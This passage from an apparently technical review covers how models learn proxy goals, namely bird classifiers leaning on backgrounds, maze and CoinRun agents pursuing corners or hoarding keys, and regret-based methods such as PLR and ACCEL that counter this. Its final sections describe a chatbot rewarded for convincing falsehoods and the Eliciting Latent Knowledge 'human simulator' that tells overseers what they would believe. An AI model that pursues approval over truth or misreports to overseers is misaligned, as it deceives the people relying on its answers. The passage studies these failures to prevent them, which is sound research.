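The last network had trained on no separating examples, yet it recognized birds almost as well as the others once the backgrounds were removed. Pretraining may have supplied its bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which served as the proxy, and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the halves always matched, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a linear classifier, trained on the network's internal features with balanced data, could identify the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not reliably identify cars and trucks, but it succeeded with those too when 1% of the network's training images broke the pattern.

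In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way on all the data, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only this small set needs group labels. For their main results, they took it from the validation data and averaged ten last layers fitted on different balanced subsets.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, DFR |
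|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 points.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer on held-out data gave large improvements over ordinary training when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but none when the balance was the same. Earlier researchers had reported that retraining helps even when the held-out examples have the same imbalance as the training set, which would let developers reduce reliance on a proxy just by setting aside some same-distribution data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that this worked because training squeezes the features of each class together, so that fresh examples give the last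 layer more to learn from, but their measurements did not support this.

Researchers found that two methods that don't use group labels also work mainly by balancing groups indirectly. One gives the classes equal weight. In CelebA, where blond people make up 15% of the training images, this raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.85% to about 2.9%. The other, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label and γ is an adjustable setting. Examples that the network got wrong therefore count for more, and many of these separate the proxy from the intended goal.

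Retraining only the last layer is not always enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to the proxy. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

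### Finding separating examples from a network's mistakes

Several methods don't use group labels in training. They train a preliminary network and treat the examples it gets wrong, or learns late, as likely to separate the proxy from the intended goal.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, explain why this can work. They prove that early in the training of a two-layer network, a feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times how much more often it agrees with the label than disagrees. The example from Bayat and colleagues illustrated the same relationship for a linear classifier.

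Suppose the animal in a picture is a feature of size 1 that always agrees with the label, and the background is a feature of size 2 that agrees with it in 95% of pictures. If the classes are equally common, the animal's contribution grows at a rate of 1, and the background's at 4 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 3.6. On an ordinary picture, the two add up to 4.6 in favour of the correct label. On a separating picture, they oppose each other and leave 2.6 in favour of the wrong label. The network therefore gets separating pictures wrong at first but corrects them later, often by memorizing them, so the preliminary network has to be small or its training has to stop early.

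*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on all the data, with each collected example repeated many times. Neither network needs group labels for training, but the researchers used a group-labelled validation set to choose the number of epochs and repetitions.

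| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The collected set matches the groups only roughly. On Waterbirds, it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. About a quarter were landbirds on water, and about half were waterbirds on water, which fit the proxy. Liu and colleagues think the network misclassified those because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating them still helped, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. On MultiNLI, where the proxy is weaker, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the collected set, compared with 1% of the training data.

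Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) used a related signal for language models in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. A training example is *forgettable* if a model gets it right at one point and wrong later, or never gets it right. They found such examples in MNLI by training a weak model that ignores word order. It could not memorize much, and 63,390 of the 392,703 pairs (16%) were forgettable. Entailment pairs have more words in common than other pairs in the full dataset, but fewer among the forgettable pairs.

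After BERT base was fine-tuned on all of MNLI for three epochs, three more epochs on the forgettable pairs alone raised its accuracy on HANS, where the word-overlap rule is wrong half the time, from 62.9% to 70.5%. Using the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 63.6%, so most of the gain came from the choice of examples rather than the longer training. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The same procedure on the Quora question pairs raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, which is still no better than guessing.

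However, a model trained only on the forgettable pairs from the start scored 68.2% on MNLI, while one trained on an equal number of random pairs scored 79.9%. BERT seems to have needed ordinary examples to learn the task before it could learn much from the exceptions.

A weak model finds exceptions only to the proxies it relies on. The forgettable pairs did not help on several other challenge sets, including one designed to defeat models that read only the second sentence. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues raised accuracy on that set from 76.5% to 78.0% by using a weak model that was given only the second sentence. The method does not require a list of exceptions, but someone may still have to guess what kind of proxy to look for.

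Selecting only misclassified examples can miss many separating ones. If the background in the earlier calculation had the same size as the animal, the total would grow at 1.9 on ordinary pictures and at 0.1 on separating ones. The network would get both kinds right, but its outputs for the two kinds would differ clearly. Yang and colleagues therefore group the outputs within each class after the first epoch or two, using a standard clustering algorithm, and draw examples from small clusters more often. Their method, SPARE, raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA.

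SPARE's advantage was largest on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, are proxies. SPARE reached 76.9%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 55.8% for JTT. JTT found fewer of the exceptions and had to weight those more heavily, which reduced reliance on one proxy but increased reliance on the other.

SPARE needs no group labels in training, though Yang and colleagues used some validation labels to choose the epoch. On a version of ImageNet with no known proxy, they instead inspected the clusters by eye and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. SPARE raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3%, but those percentages would fit a group of only 26 test images, in which case the gain is three images.

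### When the mistakes are in the labels

A preliminary network's predictions also conflict with wrong labels. In the calculation above, a mislabelled ordinary picture has 4.6 in favour of its correct label, while a separating picture has only 2.6 in favour of the wrong answer. The mislabelled picture therefore has the higher loss and looks like the better candidate for extra weight.

The effect can be severe when separating examples are rare. In the earlier dataset of a million pictures with 5% of labels wrong, about 98% of the pictures that a grass-based classifier got wrong were mislabelled ordinary ones. If JTT repeated each misclassified picture 20 times, the mislabelled copies would outnumber the correctly labelled ordinary pictures, and the second network would learn the wrong labels.

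*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added random label errors to Waterbirds and CelebA and found that JTT mainly gave extra weight to the mislabelled images, which the model memorized. The paper's own method gives extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out, such as birds on the wrong background. Randomly mislabelled images have nothing simple in common, so they don't form such a set. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) also warns that methods which favour high-loss examples tend to break down under label noise. Its method learns the groups during training, and kept better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training or group DRO when the researchers flipped labels in MultiNLI.

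A small, clean dataset with group labels can also help tell label errors from real exceptions. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each training example by its estimated effect on performance across the groups in that dataset. Mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero, and most correctly labelled ones received more weight than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong. The paper recommends spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the small dataset.

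### Variety against weight

Reweighting and collecting more data both increase the total influence of separating examples, but only collecting more data adds new ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested the two effects separately. They used training sets in which either 5% or 1% of the examples were separating, and controlled the share of separating examples in each batch. In a batch of 256, a 50% share meant 128 separating examples and a 1% share meant two. The tasks were Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour is the proxy, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where small photographs from each of ten classes usually have that class's own visual distortion, such as frost.

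| Source of separating examples | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% pool | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% pool | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% pool | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% pool | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

The figures are accuracies on test images without the misleading correlation. On both tasks, using a few examples per batch from the varied pool gave higher accuracy than heavily oversampling the small pool, even though the varied pool had only five times as many different examples and the small pool got fifty times the weight. The difference was large on Colored MNIST, though that result varied by 6 points between runs. It was smaller but more consistent on the photographs.

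Comparing the second and fourth rows approximates the effect of adding more data from the same distribution. In both rows, separating examples make up 1% of each batch, as they would at α = 1%, but the larger pool contains about five times as many distinct separating examples. With the larger pool, accuracy was 28 points higher on Colored MNIST and 13 points higher on the photographs. The comparison is inexact because a dataset five times larger would also have more varied ordinary examples.

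Lee and colleagues attribute the result to variation missing from a small pool. Handwritten digits may be thick, narrow, tilted or scribbled. If none of the separating examples of a 7 is scribbled, a network can learn to recognize those examples without learning to ignore colour on scribbled 7s. Repeating the examples adds no scribbled 7s and makes the existing ones easier to memorize. Weighting them more heavily also increases their influence without adding evidence, which is why the worst-case bound on learning from a minority group depends on the group's size, not its weight.

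Group DRO also fits small groups better than it generalizes to them. With a strong regularization penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points lower than training accuracy for the smallest group, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. This gives more weight to small groups, whose training loss is a less reliable guide to test loss. For a given C, the correction shrinks only when the group has more examples.

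Ordinary examples can sometimes supply the missing variety. Lee and colleagues train one part of a network to represent the digit and another to represent the colour, then combine the digit features of one image with the colour features of another. Most of these combinations break the usual correlation between digit and colour, and they use the many digit shapes in the ordinary examples. The method depends on the network separating the two kinds of feature well, so the researchers start swapping only after some training.

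### Validation data and empty groups

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. In Liu and colleagues' tests, JTT tuned the same way fell to a worst-group accuracy of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training tuned for the worst group. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which favour memorization.

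The validation set can be small if it is well balanced. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The Waterbirds validation set has a much larger share of separating images than the training set. If those 119 images had come from the training distribution, about six would have been separating, and probably only one or two would have shown waterbirds on land.

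*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several methods with little training data and a validation set that had the same strong correlation as the training set. There were too few minority examples to choose models and settings reliably. If a group has five validation examples and the true accuracy is 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The study also replaced the true group labels with labels from an automated tool that clusters explanations of a network's decisions, but the tool performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

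Many comparisons still rely on plentiful group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. However, it selects each model by worst-group accuracy, and its main comparison includes only methods that use group labels in both training and validation, so developers who do not know the proxy cannot expect the same results.

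*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that small groups represent the variety within them poorly, and that each additional proxy makes these groups smaller. With two classes, one proxy that is either present or absent gives four groups, but five such proxies give 64.

If α = 0, the groups in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree are empty. Group DRO has no loss to measure for them, subsampling has no examples to balance the other groups against, and JTT can collect only mislabelled or otherwise difficult examples. DFR can still work if the network represents the intended feature, but its balanced set must come from a different source.

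Another method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates the missing examples. It makes slightly altered versions of training images that change the classifier's decision, and adds them to the training data to break the correlation. In the reproducibility study, it was the most consistently effective method and the only one that needed no group labels.

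## Rare separating levels in reinforcement learning

The classifiers in the previous sections trained on fixed datasets and saw each example many times. Reinforcement learning agents often train in games or simulators where a program generates new levels during training. Training for longer therefore adds data from the same distribution, since doubling the number of steps doubles the number of levels and the number of separating levels among them.

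An agent that rarely meets the same level twice gains little by memorizing it, so memorization should be less of a problem here. But an agent learns less from a separating level than an image classifier learns from a separating photograph. The label "cow" on a photograph of a cow on sand gives the classifier the right answer. An agent that runs past the coin just gets no reward, and it has to reach the coin by accident before the reward can reinforce doing so.

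### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training instead of at the right end of the level. They tested every agent with the coin always in a random place, and counted how often each agent reached the end of the level without getting the coin. Random placement in 2% of training levels made these failures much rarer, and larger shares reduced them further. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) had posted an earlier version of the experiment in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A commenter there read the graph as showing that the 2% share cut these failures to a third, and noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often as random placement increased.

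These agents trained on a fixed pool of 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels. In many of those, an agent would still have earned the reward by simply going right. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, a policy that always headed right got a randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time. Going right therefore probably lost the reward in less than 1% of the training levels.

The maze agents were harder to correct. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner at test time wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

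This is surprising if the proxy is "go to the corner square". In a region of four squares by four, that rule misses the cheese about 15 times in 16, so separating levels are common. But "go to the top right region and look for the cheese there" never fails in such levels, so its α stays at zero until the region covers the whole maze. This would explain the slow improvement, though Langosco and colleagues don't test it.

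A similar change worked better in CoinRun. The companion site to *Goal Misgeneralization* has videos of an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level. The agent learned to get the coin wherever it was, although the rule "go to the last fifth of the level, then get the coin" would have worked equally well in training. The site gives no success rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. Still, the results from the two games suggest that the amount of variation an agent needs depends on which rule is easiest for it to learn.

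### A near-optimal policy can follow the proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied separating levels much rarer than 2%, first in theory and then by experiment. As before, separating levels have probability α in training and β in deployment, and in each one some proxy-optimal policy gets a true return more than C below the best possible. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

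Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. The proof constructs the policy:

1. In every level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy. In separating levels, it picks a proxy-optimal way of acting that loses more than C of the true return.
2. In non-separating levels, acting optimally for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the policy loses nothing.
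3. In separating levels it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
4. In deployment, separating levels have probability β and each costs more than C, so the average loss is more than βC.

With α = ε = 1%, C = 0.5 and β = 1, a policy could lose at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.5 in deployment.

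The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that it is likely. A policy that pursues the true goal is also within the tolerance, and the proof doesn't address which policy training will find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias. Having α > ε doesn't guarantee safety either. A policy that loses slightly more than C in every separating level has an average training loss of slightly more than αC, so the tolerance is certain to exclude it only if αC ≥ ε. In the example, that requires α to be at least 2%.

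Longer training can help only by bringing the policy closer to the optimum, which reduces ε.

### Ordinary training in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds for their experiments. In each, a mouse moves through a maze of 13 by 13 squares for up to 128 steps.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the reward is for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in non-separating levels and in a random place in separating ones. The proxy is to go to the corner.
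- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the reward is again for the cheese, and the proxy is to go to a dish. Cheese and dish share a square in non-separating levels and have independent positions in separating ones. Reaching either ends the episode.
- In *Keys and Chests*, each chest that the mouse opens earns a reward and uses up one key. Non-separating levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and the proxy leads the mouse to waste time on keys it cannot use.

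The last world is adapted from one by Langosco and colleagues, who trained their agent where chests were plentiful. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory.

The team varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison. Ordinary training was *domain randomization*, which draws a new batch of levels from the training distribution each round and updates the policy on them. It lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese worlds and 400 million in *Keys and Chests*. The team tested each trained agent on 256 levels from the separating generator.

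With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless separating levels made up at least about 10% of training levels in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, or about 1% in *Cheese on a Dish*. Below these proportions, they still did well in non-separating levels, and in separating levels they competently went to the corner, went to the dish or hoarded keys. They had therefore learned to navigate the mazes, but to pursue the wrong goal.

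Even rare separating levels add up to many contradictions of the proxy goal. Each round used 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps each, so 200 million steps cover about 1.6 million levels if each copy gets one new level per round. At α = 1%, about 16,000 of those levels are separating, which was not enough in *Cheese in the Corner*. Fine-tuned language models learned something from a few hundred exceptions, but they had already been pretrained, while these agents were trained from scratch.

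The 1% threshold in *Cheese on a Dish* also depends on how the agent sees the maze. It observes nine grids, of which six mark the dish and only one marks the cheese. The team repeated the dish to make it easier to learn than the cheese. When only one grid marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α, and each increase in the dish's prominence made it less robust. A threshold measured in one environment is therefore a poor guide to the α needed in another.

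### Longer training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in *Cheese on a Dish* from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values of α, further training brought diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million. The team concludes that longer training helps only slightly.

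I think these runs leave open whether much longer training would work, because they still included few separating levels. At α = 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps contain only about 1,200 of them, fewer than the roughly 1,600 in the original 200-million-step run at α = 0.1%, which also failed. Matching the 16,000 that sufficed at α = 1% would take 20 billion steps. The results are equally consistent with the agent needing a certain number of separating levels, whatever their share, and with the share itself being the obstacle. A 20-billion-step run could test this directly and would take under three days on the hardware the team used.

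The share may matter partly because most of the training before each exception rewards the proxy. Brown and Young trained maze agents to pursue one object for 3 million steps and then a different one for another 3 million. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents also came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Training for longer at a fixed α brings more exceptions, but by then an agent may already have practised pursuing the proxy a great deal. The experiment replaced one goal with another rather than mixing in rare exceptions, so it supports this argument only indirectly.

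### Regret instead of average return

The *regret* of a policy in a level is the best return that any policy could earn there minus the return that this policy earns:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V_true(π′, θ) − V_true(π, θ)

*Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose largest expected regret over all possible levels is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ)

Suppose there are only two levels. In the ordinary level, the cheese is in the corner and the best possible return is 1. In the separating level, the cheese is further away and the best possible return is 0.9, because later rewards count for less. One policy goes straight to the corner in both levels. The other goes to the cheese in both levels but takes slightly inefficient routes, which reduce its return by 0.01 each time. The separating level makes up 0.1% of training.

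| Policy | Return, ordinary level | Return, separating level | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9990 | 0.90 |
| Go to the cheese, clumsily | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.9899 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training favours the corner policy, because the cheese policy's slight clumsiness in 99.9% of levels reduces average return more than the corner policy's total failure in the other 0.1%. The cheese policy would have the higher average only if α were above about 1.1%. But its largest regret is far smaller than the corner policy's, whatever the value of α.

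Choosing levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret would not work. If a third level had walls that cut the cheese off completely, every policy would get a return of 0 there. Both policies would then have the same worst-case return, and a search for low returns would keep choosing that level, even though its regret is zero because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the lowest-return levels in *Cheese in the Corner*, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the stored levels for most values of α, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents did badly in levels of every kind.

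Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum earns a true return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever α, β and C are. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level at once, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level. Deployment is a mixture of levels, so the policy's average regret there is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels is within ε of the minimax optimum.

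The same ε is a much stricter requirement in this theorem than in the one about ordinary training. A policy within 0.01 of the best on average can fail completely in 1% of levels, while a policy with a worst-case regret of 0.01 can't fail completely in any. The theorems show that success at minimax training would rule out goal misgeneralization and that success at ordinary training would not, but they don't show that minimax training will succeed with the same effort.

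The guarantee assumes a search that can find the worst level. If the search is off by up to δ, the bound weakens from ε to ε + δ. The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant about its level. When two levels look identical but need different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can then stall, because the search keeps returning levels where the agent cannot reduce its regret, even though it could still improve in others. The paper's refined objective lets the agent keep learning in those other levels.

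### Finding and repeating high-regret levels

Nobody can search every level, so practical methods keep a store of levels that seem to have high regret. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) starts with an empty store, which here can hold 4,096 levels, and repeats the following steps:

1. In about two rounds out of three, it draws a new batch of levels from the ordinary training distribution. The current agent plays them without learning from them.
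2. It estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps those with the highest estimates, discarding lower ones when the store is full.
3. In the remaining rounds, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high estimates and those it has not used for a while. The agent trains on these levels, and their regret estimates are updated from the new results.

Suppose the mouse has started to go to the corner in every level. Its regret is then almost zero in ordinary levels but high in any level with the cheese elsewhere. When such a level turns up, PLR keeps it and trains the mouse on it repeatedly. As the mouse learns to get that cheese, the level's estimated regret falls and other levels take its place. Unlike group DRO, PLR needs no labels for which levels are separating, and nobody has to identify the proxy.

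PLR can repeat only levels drawn from the training distribution. *ACCEL* also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on. Each copy gets twelve random edits, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. The agent plays the copies, and those with high estimated regret enter the store. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or dish, or changed the number of keys and chests, so a copy was separating exactly when its original was.

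The team tried two ways of estimating regret. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. The other, an "oracle", uses a search algorithm to compute the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only because the mazes are small.

In nearly every case, these methods trained on a larger share of separating levels than the training distribution contained. In *Cheese in the Corner*, where ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels, every regret-based method was robust at 1%, and some were robust at lower values. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three worlds at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. At that α, by the same arithmetic as before, it would have drawn only about 16 separating levels from the generator in a cheese world. This is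 strong evidence that a few separating levels can be enough when a method finds, varies and repeats them.

The comparison slightly favors the regret-based methods. All methods trained on the same number of steps, but PLR and ACCEL also had to play levels to score them, and their runs took about twice as long. The extra computation can't explain the difference at low α, since ordinary training still did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 7.5 times as many training steps.

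For one maze layout, the team moved the cheese through 122 positions and tested one agent from each training set-up. The more advanced methods handled more positions, but some agents still failed to get the cheese in certain positions. In another test, the separating levels used in training had the cheese only within a region near the corner, as in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Agents from ordinary training did badly in unrestricted mazes, whatever the size of that region. The regret-based methods increased the share of these restricted separating levels, which in some cases was enough for the agent to find cheese anywhere.

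### When the regret estimate is wrong

In *Keys and Chests*, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck in the separating levels, because they have few chests.

For example, suppose an agent that collects every key always runs out of time after opening two of the three chests in a separating level. Ignoring discounting, its best and average returns are both 2, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 1. In an ordinary level, it opens three chests on some attempts and two on others, so its best return is 3, its average is 2.5, and its estimated regret is 0.5. The store therefore fills with ordinary levels, and ACCEL makes more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's extra flexibility was a disadvantage here because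 it followed the biased estimates further than PLR did. With the oracle, ACCEL worked in this world too.

The problem also occurs outside toy mazes. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that commonly used estimates of regret instead track how often the agent succeeds in a level, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. They propose training on levels with high *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

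However, the more completely an agent follows a proxy, the less likely learnability is to reveal it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is zero in any level the agent never solves, even if the level is solvable. A mouse that always goes to the dish has p = 0 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, just as it would if walls blocked the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

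Recent work on choosing training levels has mostly aimed to make agents more capable, not to change which goal they learn. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because calculating exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is rarely available in complex worlds. *Frontier Learning* (2026) applies regret-based selection to language models trained on reasoning problems. It defines a problem's regret as 1 minus the success rate if the model has solved it at least once in a set of attempts, and zero otherwise. A problem solved once in eight attempts therefore scores 0.875, compared with 0.11 for learnability, so a single lucky success is enough to give it high priority.

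Estimating regret without relying on the agent to succeed by chance requires another way to find the best achievable return. One can train a second agent to do well where the first does badly, or train a separate policy to its optimum in each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* describes the latter as requiring a lot of computation when each level takes many steps to learn.

### Creating separating levels when α is zero

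If α = 0, PLR fails because it has no separating levels to repeat. The main version of ACCEL also fails, because its edits cannot turn an ordinary level into a separating one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried three other kinds of edit.

In one version, the last of the twelve edits made the level separating with probability α and non-separating otherwise. This did worse than the main version because most copies of a separating level were no longer separating. A second version made such changes less consistently, and its results fell between those of the first and main versions. In a third version, the last edit ignored α. It put the cheese in a random place, moved the cheese and dish independently, or chose with equal probability whether keys or chests would be scarce.

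With these unrestricted edits, ACCEL filled its store with separating levels even at α = 0, using either regret estimate, and could prevent goal misgeneralization. This is consistent with the argument that same-distribution data cannot rule out a perfectly correlated proxy, because the edited levels come from a new source in which the cheese moves. ACCEL then uses regret to pick out the separating levels among them.

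The designers did not have to tell the method that the corner was a proxy, but they did have to make the cheese's position editable. Randomly varying everything a simulator can vary is a reasonable precaution against proxies nobody has thought of, but it misses any feature the simulator leaves out.

### Levels that developers can build and reward correctly

All of these methods assume that developers can train agents on separating levels once they find them. This is realistic for mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect simulators and learned world models to make it possible for many other tasks. They also argue that more capable AI systems should be better at finding or inventing high-regret situations, so the method could improve along with the agents it trains. That improvement depends on developers being able to reproduce these situations. A simulated robot can practise in thousands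 of kitchens, but a situation that arises only after deployment, such as an agent gaining access to real money, may be hard to imitate convincingly.

If every level available before deployment is non-separating, the agent could instead ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this in CoinRun, where an agent that detects an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert what to do. Each request takes the expert's time, so the method has to be judged by how many coins the agent gets at a given rate of asking. The method also relies on the agent recognizing that a moved coin makes the level unfamiliar.

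The methods also rely on the reward being correct in separating levels. Errors there matter more than in ordinary training, because searching for high regret gives rare levels a large influence. If a faulty reward function gives too much reward for some behaviour in one level in 100,000, an agent that behaves as intended in that level appears to have high regret. PLR would then keep the level and train on it repeatedly until the agent learned to exploit the fault. The same fault might have almost no effect in ordinary training.

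## When the training labels follow the proxy

Methods that find and repeat rare separating levels help only if the reward in those levels is correct. In much of machine learning, the reward or label comes from people or programs that make mistakes. If their mistakes match the proxy, as with the photographs labelled from thumbnails, more data from the same source trains the model more strongly towards the proxy.

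### Convincing falsehoods

Suppose human raters approve or reject a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns from their decisions. The raters judge 99% of the answers correctly. The other 1% are false but convincing, and the raters approve 80% of those. The intended goal is "be true" and the proxy is "be approved". They differ on the convincing falsehoods, which should all be rejected under the intended goal but are usually approved.

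Suppose also that, under either goal, the learner expects 20% of decisions on these answers to be slips. Each approval then multiplies the odds in favour of "be approved" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. On average, a convincing falsehood adds (0.8 − 0.2) ln 4, or 0.83 nats, of evidence for the proxy.

| Answers (n) | Convincing falsehoods | Approved | Rejected | Evidence for "be approved" |
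|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8.3 nats |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 83 nats |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,300 nats |

"Be approved" fits the data better at every n, and its lead grows in proportion to n. Each convincing falsehood provides 0.83 nats of evidence for it, the same amount that each separating example provided for the intended goal when 20% of labels were wrong at random. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one in favour of truth therefore reaches even odds after about 17 convincing falsehoods, which occur in about 1,700 answers.

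These raters judge 99.2% of all answers correctly, so a check of their overall accuracy would show little sign of a problem. Asking more raters would make the problem worse. If three raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides, they approve a convincing falsehood 89.6% of the time instead of 80%, because voting reinforces the mistakes most raters share, even though it removes random ones. Better judgement of convincing falsehoods would help. If the raters approved fewer than half of them, the evidence would favour truth, and more data would strengthen it.

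A learner could also explain the approvals by assuming that truth is the goal and that convincing falsehoods fool raters 80% of the time. That explanation fits the raters' decisions exactly as well as "be approved" does, so the learner needs information beyond the approvals to tell that raters are being fooled.

### Reporting what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described an early version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they think they know.

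Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally even though the video looks normal. A reporter that translates that representation into plain language will answer that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the video would believe, and answers that the diamond is safe.

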